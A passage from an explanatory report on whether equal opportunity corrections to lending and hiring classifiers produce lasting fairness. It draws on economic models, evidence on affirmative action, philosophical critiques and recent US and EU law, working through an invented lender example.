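2. The employer believes that 40% of B is qualified. Promoting B's members with unclear results would lose money on average, so it promotes only those who pass. Training raises a B member's chance from zero to 50%, which is worth 0.4. So 40% of B trains.

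Both beliefs turn out to be correct. The employer promotes 70% of A and 20% of B. No single employer can change this pattern, because people decide whether to train before they know who will employ them.

Now suppose the government requires employers to promote the same share of each group (demographic parity). Because B is small, the cheapest way to comply is to promote everyone in B with an unclear result and a third of those who fail. B's promotion rate rises to 70%. But an untrained member of B now has a 50% chance of promotion, so training is again worth only 0.4, and 40% of B trains, as before. Employers keep their low opinion of B, an outcome Coate and Loury call a patronizing equilibrium. When the requirement ends, B's promotion rate drops back to 20%. B can even end up less qualified than it started. If the job were more valuable and mistakes cost more, for example, B's qualification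 rate could fall from 50% to 25% while A's is 75%.

The same requirement ends the negative belief if the job is worth only 0.6. A's qualification rate is then 45%, and B's starts at 30%. At first the employer has to promote about a fifth of the B members who fail, but training is still worth more to B than before, and 35% of its members train. The employer can then promote fewer of those who fail, which makes training more worthwhile, and B's rate climbs to 45%. The employer would then treat the groups alike even without the requirement.

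Coate and Loury's Proposition 2 guarantees this result if a stricter standard always leads to fewer promotions, even counting the extra people who train because of it. As a rough guide, this condition holds if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest.

Their equations imply that an equal opportunity correction would work in both examples. In the first, the employer would promote members of B with unclear results but not those who fail. Training would be worth 0.6 to both groups, 60% of B would train, and the correction could then end. More generally, qualified people in the two groups have the same distribution of test results, so equal true positive rates require the same standard for both. That gives both groups the same reason to train.

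Coate and Loury recognise that requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would break the stereotype. They set this remedy aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer relied on, whereas anyone can count promotions. Software that stores every score makes such checks easier, but selective labels remain a problem. The employer has only promoted members of B who passed the test, so every member of B recorded as qualified passed it. A rule that promotes those who pass then appears to have a true positive rate of 100% in B, so the correction changes nothing.

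In the model, paying workers also works better than paying employers. A bonus for each member of B who wins a promotion makes training more worthwhile at any standard. A large subsidy to employers for promoting members of B can backfire, as the parity requirement can, by leading employers to lower the standard too far. But if employers promote nobody from a group, no bonus can persuade its members to train, and Coate and Loury conclude that a preference may then be the only way to make progress.

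### Parity at the entrance only

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model that applies parity to only one stage of a career. The model has a temporary labour market, where workers start, and a permanent one.

1. B's members start with fewer resources, so they invest less in skills and their group has a worse reputation.
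2. Firms in the temporary market must hire the same share of each group.
3. Workers build individual reputations there, which also affect how employers see the rest of their group.
4. Firms in the permanent market hire the best performers, with no parity rule.
5. As B's reputation improves, its later members have better prospects and more reason to invest, until the parity rule is no longer needed.

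An earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017), adds that the unequal outcome may never change without such a rule. It also finds that the outcome with the rule leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than group-blind hiring or hiring that uses group averages.

Hu and Chen's result probably differs from Coate and Loury's because the parity rule applies at a different stage. In Coate and Loury's model, it applies to the promotion itself, so people can get the reward without training. In Hu and Chen's, it applies to a first job, and getting the better job still depends on performance. A lender could copy this design by offering small first loans to equal shares of both groups and deciding on larger loans by repayment record alone. This would work less well if many first-time borrowers defaulted, because their defaults would damage the reputation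 that the rule is meant to improve.

### What happened when employers' duties ended

Executive Order 11246 provides evidence from real employers. President Johnson issued it in 1965, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies with sizable federal contracts to compare their workforce with the qualified people available locally, set goals for groups they employed too rarely, and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. Companies moved in and out of federal contracting, so the duty was often temporary.

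Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used workforce reports from 1978 to 2004. The main sample is 36,030 workplaces that gained contractor status and later lost it for the rest of the period. Miller compared changes in the Black share of their employees with changes at workplaces that never had a contract. The two moved together before the first contract. Five years after it, the Black share, which averaged about 14%, was about 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract. In the main estimates, growth slowed from 0.32 points a year to 0.17 once the duty ended.

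Miller's data give little support to the idea that employers kept up their efforts because they expected another contract. After four years without a contract, a workplace had only about an 8% chance of getting one in the next year, close to the chance for workplaces that had never had one. The Black share also grew at a similar pace whether or not the workplace later won another contract.

These results do not test Coate and Loury's mechanism directly, because people look for work across a whole labour market and a duty on one employer hardly changes their reasons to train. Miller suggests that the duty made employers invest in better ways to assess applicants, such as job tests, trained recruiters and links with schools, and that employers kept using these methods. Other research found that contractors used more screening methods than similar employers. But Miller cannot rule out other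 explanations, such as changed beliefs or new Black employees referring people they knew.

Other studies of the same order found smaller effects or none. According to Miller, an earlier study by Kurtulus put the effect at under 0.1 points and found that it disappeared within four years. Miller argues that such studies understate the effect because they count former contractors, which the order had already changed, among the employers not bound by it. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, a US Census Bureau working paper from 2022, modelled its method on Miller's and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group between 2000 and 2014. The lasting gains may therefore have occurred only in an earlier period.

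If Miller's explanation is right, a correction to a classifier will have a lasting effect only when the organisation learns from it. A lender that lowers B's threshold gets repayment records for people it used to refuse, and a later model can use those records after the correction ends. If the lender equalises the rates by raising A's threshold instead, it learns nothing new about B. A correction that only adjusts finished scores can also be switched off in a day, unlike a new recruitment department.

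Evidence on ending preferences statewide is less encouraging. States such as California have barred their public universities from considering race in admissions. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Examines Long-Term Outcomes of State-Level Affirmative Action Bans* (2025) describes a study of adults born between 1970 and 1994 that compared people who were over 17 when their state's ban took effect with those who were younger and probably applied under the new rules. After the bans, Black men were 1.1 percentage points less likely to complete a degree, relative to white men, and Hispanic men were 1.6 points less likely. The figures for Black and Hispanic women were 0.7 and 1.7 points.

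If earlier preferences had already removed the need for preferences, the bans should have made little difference. The effects are small, however, and other changes in those states could explain part of them. University places are also an unusually favourable case for preferences, because education itself makes people more qualified, while a loan may not.

### When no threshold can make the groups equal

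Zhang and colleagues, whose update rule tracks how people gain and lose qualifications, show how much any choice of thresholds can change a group's long-run qualification rate. If acceptance always helps people's later prospects, that rate is highest when the lender accepts everyone and lowest when it refuses everyone. The table gives both limits for group A from the earlier example and for two invented versions of group B. The middle columns show a person's chance of being qualified in the next round after a loan and after a refusal.

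| Group | If unqualified now: loan / refusal | If qualified now: loan / refusal | Long-run rate if the lender refuses everyone | Long-run rate if it accepts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% / 10% | 90% / 70% | 25% | 80% |
| B, moderate disadvantage | 20% / 5% | 80% / 60% | 11% | 50% |
| B, severe disadvantage | 5% / 2% | 80% / 60% | 5% | 20% |

Thresholds can bring both groups to the same rate if and only if the groups' ranges overlap (Proposition 2). Under moderate disadvantage, the lender could bring both groups to any rate between 25% and 50%. To reach 50%, it would have to lend to everyone in B, including people it expects to default, and keep A well below the 80% that A could reach. Under severe disadvantage, even lending to everyone in B and nobody in A would leave B at 20% and A at 25%. An equal opportunity correction is one way of choosing thresholds, so it cannot equalize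 the rates in this case either.

The alternative is to change the chances themselves, for example through training for borrowers or support for people the lender refuses. By Proposition 3, raising any of a group's four chances always raises its long-run qualification rate if there is only one equilibrium. When acceptance rates are fixed, the long-run rate is g0 / (g0 + 1 − g1), which rises with both the chance of becoming qualified (g0) and the chance of staying qualified (g1). In the earlier example, B had a g0 of 0.10 and a g1 of 0.80 and settled at 33%. If support raised B's g0 to A's level of 0.16, B would settle at 44%.

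Proposition 3 does not guarantee a smaller gap, though. In the same example, A settled at 53%, 20 points ahead of B. If a programme raised g1 by 5 points in both groups, A would settle at 64% and B at 40%, and the gap would grow to 24 points. A has more qualified people to begin with, so it gains more from help staying qualified.

What people expect after acceptance can also matter. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a contest in which an institution measures merit perfectly and applies the same rule to everyone, but one group expects to gain less from winning, perhaps because it expects lower pay. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the values their members place on winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B. If there are places for 10% of people, winning one takes effort equivalent to 0.8, so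 nobody in B finds it worthwhile.

If we count the people who make the necessary effort as qualified, the institution accepts all of them, so an equal opportunity correction changes nothing. B's selection rate would reach 80% of A's only if the institution offered places to half of all applicants, or if B's members expected a place to be worth almost 98% of what A's members expect. Narrower pay gaps or affordable childcare could make a place worth more to B's members. The model covers only one round. Celis and colleagues also note that in credit, housing or education, a disadvantaged group may have more to gain from acceptance because it has fewer alternatives.

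### Help for everyone or for one group

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, compare changes in a lender's threshold with changes in what a late payment does to a borrower. In their model, an on-time payment raises a borrower's chance of repaying in future by k, a late payment lowers it by c × k, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A borrower therefore gains on average only if their chance of paying on time is above:

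c / (1 + c)

If a late payment does twice as much damage as an on-time payment does good, c is 2 and the break-even chance is 67%.

The lender must use the same threshold for both groups. Suppose that, whatever chance of repaying we pick, a larger share of A than of B exceeds it. If the threshold is at or above the borrower's break-even point, A's average rises at least as much as B's, as long as nobody reaches a chance of 0% or 100%. Zhang and Hosoi state this result for every threshold, but it can fail below the break-even point. If everyone in A has a 40% chance of paying on time, everyone in B has a 30% chance, and c is 1, a threshold of 35% lowers A's average and leaves B's unchanged. This narrows the gap without helping anyone, which fits their broader conclusion that a threshold can close the gap only by harming the better-off group.

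They then let a policymaker reduce c. For a given budget, the reduction is twice as large if it applies only to B. If c starts at 2, a budget that could halve it for B alone would lower B's break-even chance from 67% to 50%. Spending the same budget on both groups would reduce c to 1.5 and the break-even chance to 60% for everyone. In practice, a policymaker could reduce c by limiting how far one late payment lowers a credit score, or by letting borrowers pause their payments in a crisis.

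Zhang and Hosoi simulated 20 rounds with different starting populations and different weights on equality and total gains. Helping only B tended to do better when the policymaker cared more about total gains, especially when B started far behind and a large reduction in c was possible. This is because people in A who are already close to certain repayment have little left to gain. When equality had most of the weight, changing the threshold was often enough, because holding A back counts as success. If both groups started in a strong position and close together, a large reduction in c for everyone did better.

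A test with 2021 mortgage applications from Massachusetts also favoured helping both groups when the policymaker could reduce c substantially. With c below 1, Black and white applicants both approached certain repayment without any help. But Zhang and Hosoi had no repayment data for these applicants, so they estimated their risk from four features, using a model of other people's mortgages. Their printed formula for total gains also uses the absolute value of each group's change. If the simulations used that formula, a fall in a group's average counted in a policy's favour, so the rankings need some caution.

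### Lending at a loss to raise scores

A lender can also invest in borrowers itself. In the outcome-curve example, the lender earned 100 dollars on a repaid loan and lost 400 on a default, so it broke even at an 80% chance of repayment. A borrower's credit score rose on average if the chance of repayment was above 67%. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use the term investment candidates for people between these two thresholds, whom a loan would help but who would lose the lender money at first. A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses this lender 25 dollars on average. If that person later reached a 95% chance, each further loan would earn the lender an average of 75 dollars.

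Jabbari and Wang replace equal opportunity with a limit on the difference between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. To meet it, a lender may have to invest in the group with the lower average. They define the price of fairness as the share of profit lost under this limit:

Price of fairness = 1 − (highest profit within the limit / highest profit without it)

In a single round, the price can be close to 1. Suppose the groups' averages already differ by as much as the limit allows, loans to anyone in A would be profitable and raise the borrower's score, and loans to B would lower B's scores. The lender cannot lend to anyone in A without breaking the limit, so it loses all its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be almost this high even when the two groups start with nearly identical scores, if the lender avoids loans that would both lose money and lower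 scores.

For lending over many rounds, they propose giving a loan to everyone whose score it would raise on average, including investment candidates. In one version, a borrower who defaults gets no more loans. The rule is the same for both groups, but the gap shrinks because scores have a maximum. Members of A stop gaining when they reach it, and members of B catch up. Zhang and Hosoi's result doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nobody reaches the limits. Once most borrowers have the maximum score, the lender earns the most it can on each of them, and the early losses become a negligible part of the total.

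In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than three alternatives, including maximising profit in each round. The theory behind it relies on strong assumptions. The first theorem assumes that the people the lender selects hardly ever default and that each repayment cuts their chance of defaulting next time by at least two thirds. It does not cover the investment candidates in the example, who default 20% to 33% of the time. The second theorem assumes that people receive many loans before their score changes, which reduces the effect of luck, and that a loan raises any borrower's expected score. The latter assumption rules out the overlending that made some equal opportunity corrections harmful.

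Any part of the gap that comes from people with very low scores remains, because the policy never lends to people who would lose the lender money and see their own scores fall. The lender recovers its early losses only if the borrowers stay. A competitor that waits until the borrowers have good credit records can offer them cheaper loans, because it has no early losses to recover.

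## Does correcting the classifier address the causes of unequal treatment?

Several philosophers, lawyers and economists think an equal opportunity correction leaves the main injustice in place because, unlike training, cheaper credit and temporary preferences, it is not meant to change who is qualified.

A lending example can test their arguments. Under the corrected rule, the invented lender from the start of this report accepts applicants from A who score at least 0.75 and applicants from B who score at least 0.50, so 90% of the qualified people in each group get loans. Its records are complete and accurate, which rules out residual unfairness. But 75% of A's 400 applicants are qualified, compared with 60% of B's 500. Suppose the whole difference exists because the lender screened B more strictly for twenty years. Without that screening, 375 of B's applicants would be qualified today instead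 of 300. The other 75 would default on a loan now because they could not borrow when it would have helped them. If their scores are spread like those of B's other unqualified applicants, the corrected rule refuses about 26 of them and accepts about 49, who then default.

### Taking the decision and its setting as given

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, argue that researchers have mistaken a statistical property for a social ideal. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants and its maker, Northpointe, disagreed, but the two were using incompatible statistical definitions of fairness. Green and Hu object that this debate leaves out most of what matters. COMPAS made many mistakes about defendants of both races, and comparing groups does not reveal mistakes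 that are equally common in each. The comparison also doesn't help anyone decide whether the tool's purpose is just. Judges are supposed to deter, rehabilitate and punish fairly as well as prevent further crimes, but only reoffending has data good enough for a prediction. A court that adopts the tool may therefore drift, without anyone having voted for the change, towards locking people up for what they might do.

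Green and Hu attribute Black defendants' higher rates of reoffending to centuries of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded social services. In their view, a court that acts on an accurate prediction punishes Black defendants for having lived in those conditions.

Both objections apply to the lender. Thresholds of 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B would also satisfy equal opportunity, but they would refuse 120 creditworthy people in each group. Those 240 people would have a complaint that does not depend on how the other group fares. The 75 people who cannot repay because of past screening also have a complaint, and equal opportunity excludes them from the comparison.

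In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Green developed this criticism into a proposal called substantive algorithmic fairness. A reformer starts with the inequality and considers two kinds of response before asking whether an algorithm can help. A relational response reduces the social hierarchy that makes one group look worse in the data. In the lender's case, this might mean building up savings in B. A structural response changes the decision so that less depends on it. This might mean stopping landlords and employers from using credit scores, so that a refused loan or a default does less damage elsewhere.

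The proposal reaches the 75 people, which the correction cannot do, but a lender could not carry out most of it. The proposal and the correction also conflict less than they may seem to. Green and Hu accept that fair procedures and balanced statistics are both necessary, but argue that they are not enough. Hardt and colleagues did not present the correction as proof of fairness either.

A stronger disagreement is about the political effects of correction. Green and Hu warn that people who have improved one decision may come to regard the whole system as fair and stop looking at the laws and institutions behind the gap. If this happens often, even a correction that helps B today could do harm overall. Green and Hu offer no evidence of how often it happens, and a published gap in error rates could just as well draw attention to its causes.

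### Recorded outcomes as the standard

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming". They call a measure bias preserving if a classifier that predicted every recorded outcome without error would always satisfy it, because such a measure uses the existing outcomes as the standard.

A perfect classifier for the lender would accept 300 of A's 400 applicants and 300 of B's 500. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity is bias preserving. Its acceptance rates would be 75% and 60%, which violates demographic parity, so demographic parity is bias transforming. Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as treating like cases alike. They conclude that anyone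 who uses a bias-preserving measure where there is known inequality should have to justify that choice.

The name can mislead, though. It describes what a measure permits, and a correction can still change decisions a great deal, as when the lender's correction raised B's acceptance rate from 44% to 80%. The name also covers two different problems. If the lender falsely recorded good loans as defaults, the recorded outcome is a bad standard because it is untrue. If the 75 people really would default, the record is true, and the objection is that past injustice contributed to those defaults. The charge of preserving bias is harder to answer in the second case.

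But a bias-transforming measure does not necessarily do better. The corrected rule also satisfies demographic parity, which is such a measure, yet the 75 people still cannot repay. To help them, the lender would have to change the loans or the borrowers' circumstances, and no measure of acceptance rates requires either.

The legal part of the argument also has limits. In an earlier paper, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) found that EU law deliberately has judges assess discrimination case by case, in context, instead of applying a fixed test. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) add that courts and computer scientists both often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A lender therefore cannot tell from the class of a measure whether a court would accept it.

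### Merit as a justification for inequality

Kasy and Abebe (2021), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to the idea of merit itself. Common fairness criteria require decision-makers to treat people of equal merit equally, so they allow inequality between people of unequal merit. But the decision-maker's goal determines what counts as merit. For a lender, merit means repaying a loan on terms the lender sets. Someone who would repay at 6% interest might default at 20%, so the rate the lender sets helps determine who is qualified.

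Better prediction can open a gap in access to credit without violating equal opportunity. The corrected rule now accepts 80% of each group, with a true positive rate of 90% in both. If the lender learned to predict repayment perfectly, the true positive rate would rise to 100% in both groups, which still satisfies equal opportunity, but the lender would accept 75% of A and 60% of B, a gap of 15 points.

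How bad that gap is depends on the good at stake. Everyone the perfect lender turned away would have defaulted, and a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal. Refusing applicants who lack merit, in the narrow sense that they would not repay, is therefore partly for their own sake. The objection to the gap is stronger for bail. A defendant who would miss a court date still benefits from being at home before trial, so denying bail because of a low score serves the court and not the defendant.

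Kasy and Abebe also object that comparisons between groups hide inequality within them. The corrected lender refuses 30 people in B who would have repaid but score 0.30, and their group's average does not help them. Kasy and Abebe would judge an algorithm by how it changes the distribution of welfare across individuals, and would ask who has the power to choose its goal. Judging an algorithm this way requires deciding how much each person's gain should count, and people may disagree about that. But a lender that maximises profit has already made that decision by giving its applicants' welfare no weight.

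### What a lender can control

Defenders of the correction can answer all three criticisms by arguing that lenders and governments have different responsibilities. The lender did not design the schools or the labour market. It usually cannot tell why a particular applicant is unable to repay, and if it lends to people who will default, it may hurt them and lose its depositors' money. Redistribution is a matter for elected governments, which can tax everybody to pay for it. But a lender does control how its own mistakes are distributed among the people it judges. On this view, a lender that corrects its classifier, or a court that corrects its risk tool, has done its share.

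This argument is persuasive about schools, but it doesn't show that the lender's duties end with its thresholds. In this case the lender caused the gap, and it also sets interest rates, decides how much to lend a first-time borrower, and chooses whether to phone a late payer or report them.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain why the division of labour needs its own justification. They draw on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which describes a just society, and non-ideal theory, which concerns how people should act in an unjust one. They argue that much research on fair algorithms tries to reproduce one feature of a just society, such as equal error rates, in an unjust one. This approach leaves open who should bear the burden and ignores how the disparity arose. Closing one gap while other injustices remain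 may not make things better.

The cause of the lender's original gap in true positive rates matters because different causes need different remedies. Perhaps the files left out rent payments, which would have revealed many good payers in B. Perhaps B's members had smaller savings, so even careful people looked risky. Perhaps loan officers had written discouraging notes about them. The lender could collect rent records in the first case, offer savings accounts in the second and retrain its staff in the third. Moving B's threshold to 0.50 gives the same true positive rate whichever cause was responsible, but doesn't remove any of them.

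The same reasoning counts against rejecting the correction because it uses group membership. Lenders in a just society would perhaps have no reason to consider group membership, but that doesn't mean they should ignore it after twenty years of treating one group more strictly.

Defenders can also point out that a lender can both correct its thresholds this year and support borrowers. In the example, the correction costs the lender 1,800 dollars in profit, or 24 dollars for each of the 75 people, so it would take little money from any serious effort to help them.

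The remedies can still conflict, since the correction lowers B's threshold below the level that is best for B's average credit score. A lender that wants both equal opportunity and a higher average score for B needs to decide which comes first. The evidence for the stronger remedies is also mixed, so it would be rash to postpone a correction until one of them is ready.

### Whether unequal error rates are a wrong in themselves

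Another defence of the correction does not rely on history. Under the single threshold of 0.75, the lender refused 40% of creditworthy people in B and 10% of those in A. Its inability to recognise good payers therefore mostly harmed people in B. Someone in B who would have repaid can object to this whether or not anyone wronged their ancestors.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the balance between the two kinds of error matters because it can reflect how much a lender minds each one. An accurate score helps the lender decide what to believe about an applicant, but the lender must still decide how to act on that belief. Hellman compares the ratio of one error to the other in each group and treats a difference between groups as a sign of possible unfairness, but not as proof.

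| Thresholds | Creditworthy people refused, A / B | Bad payers accepted, A / B | Refusals of good payers per bad payer accepted, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for both | 30 / 120 | 50 / 40 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
| A 0.75, B 0.50 | 30 / 30 | 50 / 130 | 0.6 / 0.2 |

The single threshold was suspicious by Hellman's measure, but the correction reverses the imbalance in the ratios rather than equalising them. The sense that errors matter morally therefore does not by itself lead to equal opportunity.

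Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that error rates can differ between groups without any unfairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor that goes by the labels treats everyone alike and uses all the available information. If the people in one room hold more coins with chances near one half, the predictor makes more mistakes there without treating anyone in that room unfairly.

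In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) reject error-rate criteria because of inframarginality, which can give groups different error rates under a single standard. They argue that the lender should estimate each person's risk as well as it can and treat people with the same risk the same way. The corrected rule breaks this principle, since it lends to 180 people in B who score 0.50 and refuses all 30 people in A with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn that equalising error rates can hurt the group it is supposed to help, for example when it leads to overlending.

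Green, like Kasy and Abebe, wants decision-makers to go further than the correction, while Corbett-Davies and Goel would undo it. Their own rule is no better for the 75 people, because it takes their risk as given.

Half of the 180 people in B who score 0.50 would repay, and much depends on why. If they are like Hedden's coins, and repayment depends on illnesses and layoffs that nobody could foresee, then the 90 who would repay are the ones who will be lucky, and they have no better claim to a loan than the other 90. If instead those 90 have steady incomes that the lender's files omit, they are already good risks, and the lender refuses them because it hasn't asked about their incomes.

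Corbett-Davies and Goel sensibly suggest collecting better information to address the second possibility. Until the lender does so, however, its ignorance will harm someone, and under a single threshold the harm falls mostly on B. A lender that approved few people from B for twenty years has probably learned less about what makes them repay, which is a reason to suspect that at least some of the 180 are good risks it has failed to recognise. A lender with equally good information about both groups would have a much weaker reason to equalise error rates.

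### What a decision-maker owes for past wrongs

Hellman defends a broader duty in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018). A life insurer might charge victims of domestic violence more because they are more likely to die early. The price may accurately reflect their risk, but the insurer is using a wrong they suffered as a reason to charge them more. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. The insurer has a reason to avoid it even though it did not commit the violence, but a large enough cost to the insurer or its other customers could outweigh that reason.

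In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman distinguishes past injustice that makes data inaccurate from past injustice that leaves it accurate, and thinks the principle matters for both. A false default on someone's file is an example of the first kind. The case of the 75 people is an example of the second, because when the lender refuses 26 of them because they could not repay, it relies on a fact that its earlier refusals created.

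But the principle doesn't require the lender to lower its threshold. About 34 of the 90 people in B who default because of the correction come from the 75, and a loan that someone cannot repay may add to the original injury. The lender could more plausibly avoid compounding injustice by offering different loans, perhaps smaller or cheaper ones, that people with less savings could manage.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that there is a separate duty to avoid compounding injustice, which is Hellman's concern. He considers it a sounder objection that accurate decisions can sustain a pattern in which disadvantage follows group membership, damaging people's equal status and future opportunities. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, illustrate his point with a bank that lends only to the wealthy. Its decisions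 are highly accurate because wealthy people can fall back on other income if an investment fails, but people from poorer families never get the chance to invest.

Two people might apply for loans from a new lender that has made no earlier decisions. Both have 200 dollars in savings and the same poor prospects of repaying. One is poor because other banks turned her away unfairly, the other because a flood destroyed his shop. On Hellman's view, the lender has a reason not to reject the first applicant that it does not have for the second. It is hard to see why the lender should favour her if both are equally badly off and it wronged neither. Hellman's defenders could answer that the lender becomes involved in the other banks' wrong if it acts on the results, but that the flood was not a wrong it could become involved in.

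The positions also require a lender to know different things. A lender trying to avoid compounding injustice would need to know why each applicant is poor, which its files seldom show, while one trying to avoid sustaining a pattern needs to know only how groups are doing. But a concern with patterns gives the people who suffered no special claim. If the lender could improve B's position by helping newcomers instead of the 75, that would address the pattern just as well.

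The lender in the example caused the harm itself, so its obligations don't depend only on whether Hellman or Eidelson is right. If its stricter screening was wrongful, it owes the 75 people repair on the ordinary principle that people should repair the harm they cause. This duty is narrower than the one Hellman describes, because it falls only on those responsible and their successors. It is also stronger, because high costs to the lender are a weaker excuse for not fulfilling it.

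An equal opportunity correction is a poor way for the lender to meet its obligation to repair its earlier wrongful refusals. The people who gain most are the 90 who now get a loan and repay it, and they include nobody from the 75. People who moved away or gave up on borrowing get nothing. To repair the harm, the lender would have to find the applicants it wrongly refused and offer them, for example, compensation or subsidised loans. The correction does help the lender meet a separate obligation to stop treating today's applicants from B worse than equally qualified applicants from A.

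### Formal and fair equality of opportunity

Under Rawls's broad view, which he called fair equality of opportunity, people of equal ability and ambition should have the same prospects. He contrasted it with formal equality of opportunity, or careers open to talents, under which everyone has the same legal right to compete for a position and selectors choose by qualifications. A society where only rich families can afford the schooling that selectors look for could satisfy the formal principle but would violate the fair one.

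The classifier rule is much closer to the formal principle, because it takes people's current qualifications as given. Schwöbel and Remmers accordingly label it "(Formal) Equal Opportunity" in their list of fairness measures. The match is imperfect, because many supporters of formal equality would forbid the lender to use group membership at all and would accept the single threshold of 0.75. The classifier rule requires more than they do, since it tests the results of a procedure as well as the grounds for each decision.

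*A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (Heidari et al., 2019) shows that equalized odds can also express Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. This requires assuming that a person's true outcome reflects what they are accountable for, such as effort, and not their social background. The assumption might hold for a test of something everyone had the same chance to learn. It is far-fetched for loans, because family wealth affects who can repay.

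In the example, 375 people in B would be qualified if talent and effort alone determined who was. The corrected lender makes loans that will be repaid to 270 of them, or 72%, compared with 90% in A. The two groups therefore have equal opportunity by the formal standard, but B is 18 percentage points behind by something close to the fair standard. No threshold can close that gap, because some of the 375 cannot repay a loan in their current circumstances.

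Schwöbel and Remmers think designers should aim for more than the formal standard and use algorithms to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. They would require a decision-maker to state its long-term goal, the measure it will use and the effects it expects. They apply this approach to European efforts to put more women on company boards, including quotas. Requiring the same of the lender would at least expose the mismatch if it promised to repair B's position but measured only B's true positive rate.

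### Current law

Group-specific thresholds are legally risky in the United States. Federal law bans lenders from considering race or sex when they judge creditworthiness, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from setting different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Disparate-impact rules gave organisations a separate reason to look for gaps, since they prohibit neutral practices that have unequal effects and no adequate justification. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told federal agencies to give enforcement of these rules low priority. A lending rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 went further and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The rule also stops lenders from using race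 or sex to decide who can join special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged borrowers (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *12 CFR Part 1002*). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed against the rule on October 29. In employment, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that federal disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, but private claims remain available (AGG, *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*). The housing department has proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in housing in 2015 (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). EU law leaves some room for positive action, although the Court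 of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995). Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release, which can include credit scoring, to eliminate or reduce that risk as far as possible. The article does not prescribe a fairness criterion, and its feedback-loop provision does not cover models that stay fixed after release. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.
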